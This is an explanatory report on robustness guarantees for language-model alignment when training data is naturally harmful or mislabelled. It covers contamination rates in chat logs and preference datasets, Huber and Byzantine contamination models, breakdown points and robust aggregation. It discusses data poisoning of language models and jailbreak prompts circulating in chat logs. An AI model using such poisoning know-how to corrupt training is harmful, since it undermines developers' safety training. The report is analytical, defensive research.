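# Robustness Guarantees for Alignment When Harmful Training Data Occurs Naturally

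## What is naturally occurring harmful data, and what would a guarantee against it say?

Naturally occurring harmful data is training material that is unsafe, wrong or mislabelled, though nobody put it there to damage the model. Language models train on a lot of it because their developers use more text than any staff could read. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical statement that bad training data can do no more than a certain amount of damage. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved many such guarantees, mostly for corrupted measurements, faulty machines or deliberate attackers. It is not obvious whether these guarantees also apply to chat logs and careless labels.

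### From raw text to a model that refuses

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages in turning one into a chatbot: pre-training, instruction tuning and an optional stage that uses human judgements. In pre-training, developers train the model on a huge body of web pages and code. In instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning, they supply requests with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more likely. The aim is an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intended, which in practice mostly means helping with ordinary requests and declining dangerous ones. Researchers call declining a request "refusal" and measure its failures by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with.

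The third stage needs preference data, which consists of pairs of responses labelled to show which is better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected a widely used set, HH-RLHF, for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that gave two replies at each turn. In roughly three quarters of the comparisons they picked the more helpful and honest reply, and in the rest they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one.

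A reward model turns such labels into scores. In the common Bradley–Terry version, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, set out, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and minimizes this loss over the pairs:

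−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the request, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. π is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, σ is the logistic function from the previous formula, and β controls how far π can drift from that copy. A mislabelled pair swaps y_w and y_l, so the formula pushes the model towards the worse response.

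In federated learning, the data never leaves its owners. Each participating device trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns an update, and a central server averages the updates. Nobody can read through the raw data before training. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer debugging vulnerable code, whose files are legitimate but would be bad training data.

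### How much of it there is

Chat logs are the most closely studied source. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish the transcripts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations that users of five commercial chatbots chose to share by public link. OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic classifier, gives roughly comparable figures for all three. The table's ShareChat row comes from Yan and colleagues and the rest from Zhao and colleagues.

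| Dataset | Origin of the prompts | User turns flagged | Model turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users of the free ChatGPT service | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (sample of 1,000) | Visitors comparing chatbots | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | Users who shared links | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourcing | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| Dolly | Experts | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% | 0.02% |

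Real users, then, contribute far more of this material than hired experts or machines do. The percentages are less certain than they look, though. When Zhao and colleagues added a second classifier, Detoxify, the share of WildChat user turns flagged by at least one of the two rose to 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Manual checks suggested that most of the turns flagged by only one classifier were toxic.

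For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) used human labels instead. Four researchers labelled users' opening messages to the Vicuna chatbot, after a machine filter had removed those that were very probably harmless. They found 7.10% of 10,166 messages toxic. OpenAI's tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages in their test. With that recall and the precision they measured, using the tool alone would have given a rate near 1%.

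The measured rate of harmful data also depends on whether one counts messages or conversations. Zheng and colleagues found at least one flagged message in 54,427 of their million conversations, or about 5%, and warned that the flagging tool probably missed more. Their conversations also come from an unusual site. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

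For training, the model's reply matters more than the user's request, since a harmful request followed by a refusal is a good example to learn from. The share of harmful replies varies widely between logs. Zheng and colleagues found a flagged reply in 2.7% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, which had no safety training, and in 0.2% of those with Llama-2-13B-chat. The gap is wider still on dangerous requests. Vicuna had about 85% as many conversations with a flagged reply as with a flagged request, compared with 6% for Llama. A log can therefore be almost clean overall but mostly harmful on the one kind of input where refusal matters. This shows up in the local contamination rate, the fraction of bad examples among examples of one kind of input, but not in an overall percentage.

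Preference labels look worse than chat logs, although a "wrong" label is harder to define. Bai and colleagues compared Anthropic researchers' choices with crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found that they agreed about 63% of the time, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers erred on 37% of pairs. If both groups erred independently at the same rate e, they would agree with probability (1−e)² + e², so 63% agreement implies that e is about 25%.

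Agreement rates in other projects are both above and below that 63%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites 77% agreement for a team that worked closely with its labellers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on a single overall preference and 66.53% of the time on safety alone.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF with a language model as judge. They showed it 1,490 randomly chosen pairs, each beside the similar pair that most contradicted it, and the judge faulted 14.9% of the randomly chosen pairs. When they searched more suspicious pairs, they found "safety inversions", where a worker had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. The 14.9% figure comes from one judge, and when the team used judges from three companies on the dataset's test portion, all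 three agreed on only 48% of pairs.

Annotators often disagree without either making an error. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, and traced most of this to differing tastes in length and formatting or to requests whose meaning was unclear. For safety labels, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two language models used as annotators conflict on 10–20% of examples in BeaverTails, a set of safety-labelled answers. Individual annotators are also inconsistent. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they rated. A contamination rate measures how many examples depart from an intended distribution, and it is not always clear that preferences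 have one.

Honest factual mistakes are less ambiguous. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports a hand check of 50 examples from a filtered part of HH-RLHF, in which over 40% of the "chosen" answers were incorrect. The sample is small and selected, so the figure is weak evidence about the whole dataset.

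Public code contains old bugs. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, traced the version histories of 87 million files in the cleaned edition of the Stack v2, a standard training set for coding models. For 19,944 of those files, a later published version fixed a publicly catalogued security vulnerability. This is only 0.02% of the files, but it is a lower bound, because the method misses unreported vulnerabilities and any that the programmer didn't name in the note accompanying the fix.

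*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify a million web pages from each of three collections, separating toxic pages from those that merely discuss a harmful topic, such as news reports or medical advice. Toxic pages made up 4.1% of unfiltered Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb; the last two had already been filtered. On a hand-labelled test set, the classifier found 79% of toxic pages.

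### The four parts of a guarantee

A robustness guarantee needs four parts: an assumption about what the bad data can look like, a budget ε for how much of it there is, a training procedure, and a bound on a stated loss. The guarantee is that, for every training set that satisfies the assumption within the budget, the procedure returns a model whose loss is at most some function of ε and the number of examples n, except with a small probability δ.

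A toy case shows how the parts interact. A developer wants to know what share p of careful raters would prefer refusal to compliance on one dangerous request, and collects n labels. Assume that up to εn of the labels may be wrong, in any pattern whatever. The procedure is simply to take the observed share. Each wrong label moves that share by 1/n, so together they move it by at most ε, and with probability at least 1−δ the estimate falls within

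ε + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true p. Collecting more labels shrinks the second term and leaves the first where it was.

If each label instead flips independently with a known probability ε below one half, the expected observed share is q = (1−ε)p + ε(1−p), and the developer can solve for p = (q−ε)/(1−2ε). The error in this estimate shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows, whereas the previous assumption, with the same budget, leaves an error of up to ε however many labels there are.

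The choice of loss needs as much scrutiny as the assumption. Song and colleagues trained a model on HH-RLHF with and without cleaning the flagged labels, and measured how often it ranked the better response first. The best cleaned version gained about half a percentage point over the whole test set. The gain reached 3.5 points on the 142 test pairs whose labels the judge had found to be inverted, scored after correction. A bound on average error could therefore hold even if the model failed on the rare requests that matter for safety. A guarantee for alignment should instead use a loss something like the attack success rate.

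Many defences lack the fourth part. Zhu and colleagues assume that each device holds a mixture of clean and toxic examples, make 40% of about 16,000 prompts harmful, and have a small classifier on the device replace unsafe answers with refusals. They measure an attack success rate of 14.0% on a standard set of harmful requests. This result is useful, but it covers one model on one mixture and gives no guarantee for others.

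### Nobody meant it, but is it harmless noise?

Even when no attacker is involved, the assumption that errors in the data are not worst-case needs its own evidence. It is a mathematical assumption about the pattern the errors form, and it does not follow from the fact that the data arose without harmful intent.

In the earlier toy case, with p = 0.6 and ε = 0.15 (close to the rate from Song and colleagues' judge), independent flips lower the observed share of votes for refusal to 0.57, so refusal still wins. If the errors instead all run the same way, because hurried raters favour whichever answer looks fuller, the share drops to 0.45 and the majority label trains the model to comply. Correcting for random flips makes the estimate slightly worse, at 0.43. Raters who are all trying to do the job properly can therefore do as much damage to the estimate as 15% of the labels could do in that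 direction.

Real errors do seem to tend in particular directions. The workers who rewarded dead links repeatedly made the same mistake. Toxic chat is also clustered. Zhao and colleagues counted nearly 10,000 uses of seven jailbreak prompts (texts written to trick a chatbot out of refusing), many of them exact copies of versions circulating online. Examples like these are correlated rather than independent noise, but nobody selected them to create the most damaging possible dataset. A worst-case guarantee would therefore cover them but be too pessimistic, perhaps uselessly so.

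The experimental literature shows that intent matters little to the mathematics. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied two malicious scenarios and one they call imperfect curation, in which a well-meaning company trains on news articles that happen to lean to one political side. They built all three datasets the same way, with 5,000 examples of which between 0 and 2% came from a harmful source. A malicious attacker is also not necessarily a worst-case one. In one of the scenarios, the attacker posts bad text online and hopes that a developer will collect it, but cannot see the final training set and choose which examples to replace, as the strongest adversaries in the theory can.

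Two families of theory could apply to data like this. Huber's contamination model, from statistics, mixes the intended distribution with an arbitrary second one, and an estimator's breakdown point is the fraction of contamination it can tolerate. The Byzantine model, from distributed computing, lets some participants in training send any message. Zhu and colleagues contrast this threat with the "unintended data poisoning" of unaware users. Which model better describes the loss of alignment that follows when nobody planted the harmful data, and what could a developer honestly guarantee where neither fits?

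## What does Huber's contamination model assume, and what does a breakdown point measure?

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model of bad data that is still the usual starting point in robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions when some of the data are wrong. Under Huber contamination, each example is an independent draw from the mixture

(1−ε)P + εQ

Here P is the intended distribution, ε is the contamination rate and Q can be any distribution. Each example is drawn independently, from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise, and the developer isn't told which examples came from Q. If ε is 1%, about 100 of 10,000 examples will come from Q, give or take 10 or 20.

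For a set of training chats, P would cover requests paired with the replies the developer wants, and Q would cover everything else, including harmful replies and wrong facts. Q can mix many sources and put a lot of weight on a few texts, so the heavily copied jailbreak prompts in WildChat are compatible with Huber's model.

Huber contamination is a worst-case model, although its description involves no attacker. A guarantee under it has to hold for every Q, including one chosen by an adversary who knows both P and the training procedure. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) makes this explicit in its definition. The adversary is weak because they must choose Q before the sample is drawn and cannot change anything afterwards. The guarantee covers natural errors because whatever distribution they follow is one of the possible Qs, but the model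 does not describe how such errors arise.

### What Huber's adversary cannot do

The mixture model still assumes that bad examples are independent of one another, which fails if, say, a single decision about whether to include a forum determines whether thousands of bad posts enter the data. More importantly for labels, it assumes that the adversary can add bad examples but cannot selectively remove good ones.

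Suppose 1% of examples are dangerous requests that should be labeled "refuse", and raters mislabel half of them. Then 0.5% of all labels are wrong, but correct refusals are half as common as they should be. In Huber's mixture, every kind of good example keeps at least 1−ε of its intended share, so ε must be at least 50%. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (Welz, 2024) gives the general formula: the smallest ε that turns one distribution into another is one minus the lowest ratio of new probability to old across all possible outcomes. In this example, this smallest ε equals the local contamination rate on dangerous requests, which is 100 times the overall error rate.

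Other contamination models relax these limits. The definitions below follow Canonne and colleagues and *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026).

| Model | What the adversary may do | Sees the sample first? |
|---|---|---|
| Huber (additive) | Choose Q, from which the bad examples are independent draws | No |
| Oblivious | Choose the individual bad examples, which may be related to one another | No |
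| Subtractive | Delete a part of P that has probability ε | No |
| Total variation | Swap P for any distribution within distance ε of it | No |
| Strong | Replace any εn of the n examples | Yes |

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By this measure, the data with the mislabelled refusals above is only 0.5% away from the intended data. Subtractive contamination also has natural causes. For example, a toxicity filter that throws out good refusals because they mention weapons deletes part of P without adding anything.

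Whether bad labels are added to good ones or replace them can change the outcome. In the earlier case of one dangerous request, replacing 15% of the labels, all in one direction, cut support for refusal from 60% to 45%. If the same share of bad labels enters through Huber's mixture, it reduces the shares of good labels for and against refusal in the same proportion, so support is 0.85 × 0.6 = 51% and refusal keeps its majority.

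For one well-studied task, deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample, the gap is at most a factor of two in ε. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that testing under total variation contamination at rate ε requires at most a constant multiple of the examples needed under Huber contamination at rate 2ε.

They also found that, for some pairs of distributions, a test tuned to a contamination rate just below the true ε does about as badly as guessing, with its two error probabilities adding up to almost 1 on large samples. They constructed those pairs to show the effect, so it may not be typical. Still, a developer whose estimate of toxic chat could be 1% or 7% depending on the measuring tool does not know ε nearly that precisely.

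### Does it matter whether the adversary sees the data?

People who mislabel preference pairs by accident don't choose their errors by studying the rest of the dataset. If a guarantee against strong contamination were much harder to obtain than one against an oblivious adversary, pursuing it would be wasteful when the harm occurs naturally.

Blanc and Valiant proved that the two kinds of adversary are equivalent if the developer can collect enough data. Take any procedure that works on n examples against an oblivious adversary. Collect a larger set of m examples, let an adaptive adversary inspect and corrupt it, and run the procedure on n examples picked from it at random. For any yes-or-no check on the output, the adversary's best chance of forcing a "yes" differs between the two situations by at most τ, provided that

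m = O( n⁴ (ln k)² / τ⁴ )

where k is the number of things into which the adversary may turn any one example. For flipping a binary label or deleting an example, k is 2. For replacing an example with anything whatsoever, k is the number of possible examples, so the result needs a finite set of them. Continuous data need rounding first.

The random subsample limits the adversary, who cannot know which examples the procedure will use. Blanc and Valiant use coin flips to explain the advantage that remains from seeing the data. An adversary who may change half of a set of fair flips can make them all heads or all tails, depending on which was already more common. No single distribution fixed in advance reproduces this behavior. But an oblivious adversary could toss a coin beforehand to choose between "all heads" and "all tails", and choosing randomly between two plans is never more effective than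 using the better one.

The theorem pairs each oblivious adversary with its own adaptive version. It pairs the total variation model with strong contamination, and Huber's model with an adversary who sees the sample but may only add to it, so it does not make strong contamination equivalent to Huber's model. The sample size it requires is also far from practical. With n = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, the expression n⁴/τ⁴ is already 10¹⁶, far more examples than any fine-tuning set contains. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable, since Blanc and Valiant show that estimating how many different values a distribution can take needs roughly √N examples against oblivious deletion and roughly N against adaptive deletion, where N is the number of candidate values.

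Canonne and colleagues found another such separation in Gaussian mean testing. Each example is a list of d measurements with normally distributed noise, and the task is to tell whether the true average is zero or at least a distance α from zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed against an adaptive adversary is

max( √d/α², dε²/α⁴ )

and against an oblivious one it is

max( √d/α², dε³/α⁴, min( d^(2/3) ε^(2/3) / α^(8/3), dε/α² ) ).

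When d is very large compared with 1/α and 1/ε, the dominant terms are dε²/α⁴ for an adaptive adversary and dε³/α⁴ for an oblivious one. The oblivious case then requires only ε times as much data, or about a hundredth at 1% contamination. However, the tester that achieves this takes impractically long to run, and Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that every fast tester needs as much data against an oblivious adversary as against an adaptive one.

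Estimating the mean takes on the order of d/α² examples against either adversary, so the gap that appears in testing does not appear here. Training a model is more like estimation than testing, so assuming that the adversary hasn't seen the data probably gains little. It seems to matter more whether the bad examples replace good ones and where they fall.

### The breakdown point of the mean and the median

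The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the value it would have on clean data. Frank Hampel introduced it around 1970 for infinitely large samples, and David Donoho and Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983.

The nine scores 1 through 9 have a mean and a median of 5. Changing the 9 to 9,000 raises the mean to 1,004, and a large enough replacement could raise it to any value. Since one bad score is enough to do this, the mean of n scores has a breakdown point of 1/n, which goes to zero as the sample grows.

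The median withstands many more changes. An adversary can change four of the nine scores to enormous numbers, and the middle score will still be one of the five untouched ones. By changing a fifth, the adversary can make the median any value. The breakdown point is therefore 5/9, and it tends to one half in large samples. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, use Donoho and Huber's other convention, in which the adversary adds bad values to a good sample instead of changing existing ones, but the limit is still one half.

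The breakdown point can be lower in more than one dimension. A common generalisation of the median is Tukey's median, the deepest point in the data, meaning that the smallest share of the data any plane through it can cut off is as large as possible. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, give its breakdown point as 1/3 for large samples and prove the same value for a related estimate of the data's spread.

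### How far the estimate moves before it breaks

If an estimator has a breakdown point of one half, its error stays finite under 49% contamination, but that error can still be large.

The worst case is easy to derive for the median. Suppose the good data follow the standard normal distribution, whose median is 0, and let Φ(m) be the share of that distribution lying below m. An adversary who wants to push the median up should place all of Q above the point where the new median will end up. Everything below the new median m is then good data, and good data make up 1−ε of the mixture, so

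(1−ε) Φ(m) = 1/2, which gives m = Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1−ε)) ).

At ε = 1%, the fraction in brackets is 0.505 and the median moves by 0.013 standard deviations. At 10%, the fraction is 0.556 and the median moves by 0.14 standard deviations. The maximum bias curve, or maxbias curve, plots this worst shift against ε. For an estimate T, the worst shift is the largest distance between T's value on the mixture and its value on P, over all choices of Q. The breakdown point is the value of ε at which the curve goes to infinity. The table uses the formulas in Adrover and Ruiz.

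| Contamination rate | Median, one dimension | Tukey's median, two or more dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.47 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | unlimited |
| 50% | unlimited | unlimited |

The mean would show "unlimited" in every row.

These numbers depend on the contamination model. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines the maximum bias and the breakdown point separately for additive and for total variation contamination. For the ordinary median, an adversary who can delete data as well as add it would move a fraction ε of the data from below the median to above it, so that the shifted median m satisfies Φ(m) − ε = 1/2. This nearly doubles the shift, from 0.14 to 0.25 at 10% contamination and from 0.013 to 0.025 at 1%.

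Collecting more data reduces the random error but not the bias. With 10% of the data placed above the median in this way, the random error of the sample median is about 1.4/√n. At 100 examples that is 0.14, the same size as the bias. At 10,000 examples the random error is 0.014, but the bias is still 0.14. More generally, *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) puts the median's squared error on the order of σ²(1/n + ε²) when ε is below one fifth, where σ is the standard deviation of the good data. Once n is well above 1/ε², which is 100 at 10% contamination and 10,000 at 1%, more examples from the same source barely reduce the error.

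Adrover and Ruiz discuss a similar bound for Tukey's median in d dimensions, where the squared error is of order max(d/n, ε²). More data stops improving this bound once n reaches about d/ε². They point out that the constant factor hides the maxbias curve, which gives the worst-case bias at each ε, so the ε² term understates the error as ε approaches 1/3.

Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any location estimate that shifts by the same amount when a constant is added to every data point.

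The adversary does not need extreme values to reach this worst case, because all bad values above the new median affect it equally, whether they are 0.2 or 2,000. *Higher order asymptotics for the MSE of the sample median* (2010) studies contamination that becomes rarer as the sample grows and finds that the bad values need only lie beyond a small multiple of √(log n / n) on one side of the centre, which it calls "an astonishingly modest contamination". Natural errors could therefore realistically cause this bias. Raters who share a slight bias could come close to the worst case for a median without producing a single rating that looks odd.

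Bad data are easier to deal with when they look odd. Klooster and Nielsen proved that certain estimators that stop responding to distant values converge on the right answer when the bad values move ever further from the good ones as the sample grows. They also proved that the median never converges on the right answer when the contamination sits just beyond the good data on one side. But a harmful reply in fluent, polite English is not obviously far from a good reply by any measure an estimator could use.

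### Thresholds instead of infinity

The median's breakdown point is the same for almost any set of nine scores, whether they are bunched together or spread out. What a user of the median usually wants to know is how many scores could be wrong before the answer changes by an amount that matters. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define a quantity for this. Fix a deviation η. The threshold breakdown point is

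BP_η = (1/n) × the smallest m such that changing some m of the n values can move the estimate by at least η.

For the scores 1 to 9 with η = 2, the adversary has to move the median from 5 to 7 or to 3. Changing the 1 to a huge number raises the median only to 6, but changing the 2 as well raises it to 7. The threshold breakdown point is therefore 2/9, or 22%, well below the classical 5/9. If the scores instead ran from 4.6 to 5.4 in steps of 0.1, four changes could raise the median only to 5.4, so the threshold breakdown point for η = 2 would be 5/9, the same as the classical one.

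Letting η go to infinity recovers Donoho and Huber's definition. One can instead fix the number of changed values and find the largest shift, which gives a maxbias curve for one particular dataset. Ke and Avella Medina derive exact formulas for a class of one-dimensional estimates that includes the median, and give a method for putting confidence intervals around the results.

The idea also applies to decisions. In one trial, 10 men took calcium and 11 took a placebo to test whether calcium lowered blood pressure. The effect was not significant at the 5% level, but changing one man's measurement would have reversed that conclusion. At the much stricter 0.1% level, changing one measurement could not have reversed it. The robust estimates used in the test would not break down in the classical sense until half the measurements in a group were bad.

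In alignment, a threshold is almost necessary because the quantities being measured are bounded. An attack success rate, for example, cannot go to infinity. Adrover and Ruiz define breakdown slightly more generally, as the estimate leaving every compact set (for ordinary numbers, every closed and bounded set) of allowed values. But the interval from 0 to 1 is itself such a set, so an attack success rate can never leave it. By this criterion, a model that complied with every harmful request would still not have broken down, and the guarantee would be worthless because every training procedure would satisfy it perfectly.

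The same problem arises with correlations, which always lie between −1 and 1, so the bias can never exceed 2. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) adopts an earlier proposal that counts a correlation estimate as broken when contamination makes it negative for two perfectly correlated variables. Measuring breakdown with an attack success rate also requires deciding which failures matter. A developer might pick a rise of ten percentage points over the clean model and ask what share of bad examples could cause it.

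Bounded data also change which procedures look fragile. The mean has a breakdown point of zero when measurements can be arbitrarily large, but yes-or-no labels are bounded. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 raters' labels favour refusal. This share is a mean of zeros and ones, and lowering it by 0.1 to produce a tie takes 100 changed labels, so the threshold breakdown point is 10%.

A language model's threshold breakdown point can't be measured exactly in practice, because the definition covers every possible set of m changed examples and nobody can retrain a model on all of them. An experiment that mixes in one kind of harmful data can only give an upper bound. If replacing 2% of the examples raises the attack success rate by ten points, the threshold breakdown point for that rise is at most 2%. If the rate rises by less, the breakdown point could still be 2% or lower, because a different set of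 replacements might raise the rate by ten points.

### What the theory proves about neural networks

Most breakdown results concern simple summaries such as medians. In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) proved one for neural networks that predict a number. Least squares, the usual way to train such a network, minimizes the average squared gap between prediction and data. If the noise in the data is normally distributed, this is the same as maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the observed data most probable. Ghosh and Jana showed that maximum-likelihood training has a breakdown point of zero in large samples, meaning that any fixed fraction of bad data, however small, can send the network's predictions or its estimate of the noise to infinity.

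Their alternative replaces the likelihood with a β-divergence, a measure of mismatch between data and model that gives less weight to data points that are improbable under the model. With normal noise, the influence on the network of a point s standard deviations from the prediction is proportional to s·exp(−βs²/2), compared with s under least squares. At β = 0.5, a point one standard deviation away keeps 78% of its least-squares influence, and a point five away keeps about 0.2%. The breakdown point is one half for every β above 0 and up to 1.

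In simulations with up to 30% contamination, on networks with 16 to 10,351 parameters, the method gave more stable predictions than earlier robust methods in most settings. Training on absolute instead of squared errors, a common remedy, does not give the same protection, because its breakdown point is also zero when both the inputs and the outputs can take extreme values.

The figure of one half depends on several assumptions:

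- The noise is independent from one example to the next, and its density is log-concave, which roughly means a single peak with tails that fall off at least exponentially. Normal and logistic noise both qualify.
- The clean data really do follow the network model for some setting of its parameters.
- The network's predictions determine its parameters, apart from harmless symmetries such as swapping two hidden units.
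- The contamination affects the outputs, has a reasonably well-behaved density, and moves off to infinity, so that in the limit none of it remains in any bounded range.

The last assumption fits a sensor that returns absurd readings, which makes the result hard to apply to language models. A harmful reply in a training set is plausible text. The model often gives it a higher probability than the refusal that should have been there, so a method that discounts improbable examples could discount the refusal. The discouraging half of the theorem does not apply either, because it relies on outputs that can grow without limit, and a language model's outputs are probabilities, which are bounded.

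Text is closer to the categorical data that Welz studies, where outcomes need not have a size, an order or a distance from one another. Such data can't have outliers in the usual sense, so Welz compares how often each outcome occurs with how often the model predicts it, and limits the influence of outcomes where the two frequencies differ greatly. When the number of outcomes is finite, the contamination that moves the data furthest from the model, by Welz's measure, puts every bad example on a single outcome. For a Huber-style version that caps each outcome's influence, that outcome is the rarest one.

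This approach requires a model too rigid to fit every possible set of observed frequencies. If the model is a single free probability, such as the chance of refusing a given request, Welz notes that every estimator in the family reduces to the observed proportion in large samples, so the robust version has no advantage over the ordinary one. A language model flexible enough to reproduce its training frequencies on dangerous requests may be close to this case. If half of the training examples for those requests show compliance, the examples contain no evidence that refusal was the intended behaviour.

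## Does the Byzantine model fit harm that is spread across honest participants?

The Byzantine model describes bad participants in training, rather than bad examples as Huber's model does. It assumes that some machines may do anything and that the rest follow their instructions. This suits federated learning, where many clients hold the data and the server sees only the updates they return. But the model treats the data of every client that follows instructions as good by definition, and a lot of naturally occurring harm is in that data.

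### From generals to training clients

The Byzantine model takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. In the problem, generals surrounding a city must agree by messenger whether to attack, but some of them are traitors who may send different messages to different colleagues. Lamport and his co-authors proved that, if the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can guarantee agreement only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. The generals represent computers in a network, and the traitors represent computers with any kind of fault, including an ordinary hardware failure.

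In distributed training, a server holds the current model and sends it to n workers, which federated learning calls clients. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. The server combines the gradients and takes a step:

θ_new = θ_old − γ F(g₁, …, g_n)

Here θ is the model's parameters, γ is the step size, g₁ to g_n are the workers' gradients, and F is the rule that combines them. In ordinary training, F is the average. Up to f of the workers are Byzantine, which means they can send any numbers, coordinate with one another, and react to everything the honest workers and the server exchange. The other workers are honest, which means only that they follow the procedure.

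A single Byzantine worker can move an average anywhere. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits this influence. Because everyone trusts the server, the workers don't need to solve the full Byzantine generals problem, and the limit on bad participants rises from one third to one half. It can't go higher. If five of ten workers may be Byzantine, and five send one gradient while the other five send a very different one, either group could be the honest one.

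### What a robust aggregation rule promises

The simplest robust rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the workers' n values, and the trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. Krum, another common rule, picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave a definition that covers all of these. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁ to x_n and every group S containing n−f of them,

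‖F(x₁, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the group's average and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In words, the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates is at most κ times the variance of those honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every group of n−f workers because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one.

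A small example shows why κ cannot be zero. Five workers send the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and one of them may be Byzantine. If the worker who sent 6 is Byzantine, the honest variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 1. But that worker may be honest, and one of the workers who sent 1 may be Byzantine. The honest average is then 2.25, the honest variance is 4.69, and the squared error from returning 1 is 1.56, a third of that variance. So no rule can have κ below 1/3 here. For general n and f, the lower limit is f/(n−2f).

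The table gives the values that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues derived for common rules, where r is f/(n−2f). The values omit constant factors, so the table is more useful for seeing how κ grows with f than for ranking the rules.

| Rule | κ, constants omitted | 1 of 10 Byzantine | 4 of 10 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.13 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.14 | 6 |
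| Krum | 1 + r | 1.13 | 3 |
| Median | (1 + r)² | 1.27 | 9 |

The median's κ stays near 1 even when almost no participants are Byzantine, because the median of varied honest updates differs from their average. The team's remedy is nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n−f updates closest to it, including the update itself. Applying Krum or the median after this step reduces κ to the order of f/n.

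In a federation of chatbot users, the worker who sent 6 could be the one client with many good examples of refusals. In that case, a rule that returns 1 discards the data that would have kept the model safe. This difficulty is inherent in the problem because an honest client with unusual data can look just like a Byzantine one.

### When honest workers hold different data

The more the honest workers differ, the weaker the promise becomes. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measured the differences with two numbers, G and B, for which

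(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

at every setting θ of the parameters. H is the set of honest workers, L_i is worker i's loss, L_H is the average honest loss and ∇ denotes a gradient. G covers the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. B lets the disagreement grow as the model moves away from that point. Earlier theory had assumed that B was zero, which fails even for fitting a straight line by least squares.

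They proved that no training procedure can guarantee any finite error unless

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

The breakdown point is one half when B is 0, one third when B is 1, and one quarter when B² is 2. Below the breakdown point, the unavoidable error is proportional to G² · f/(n − (2+B²)f). With 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, the fraction is 0.125 when B is 0 and 0.5 when B² is 6. When B² is 8, the breakdown point falls to 10%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

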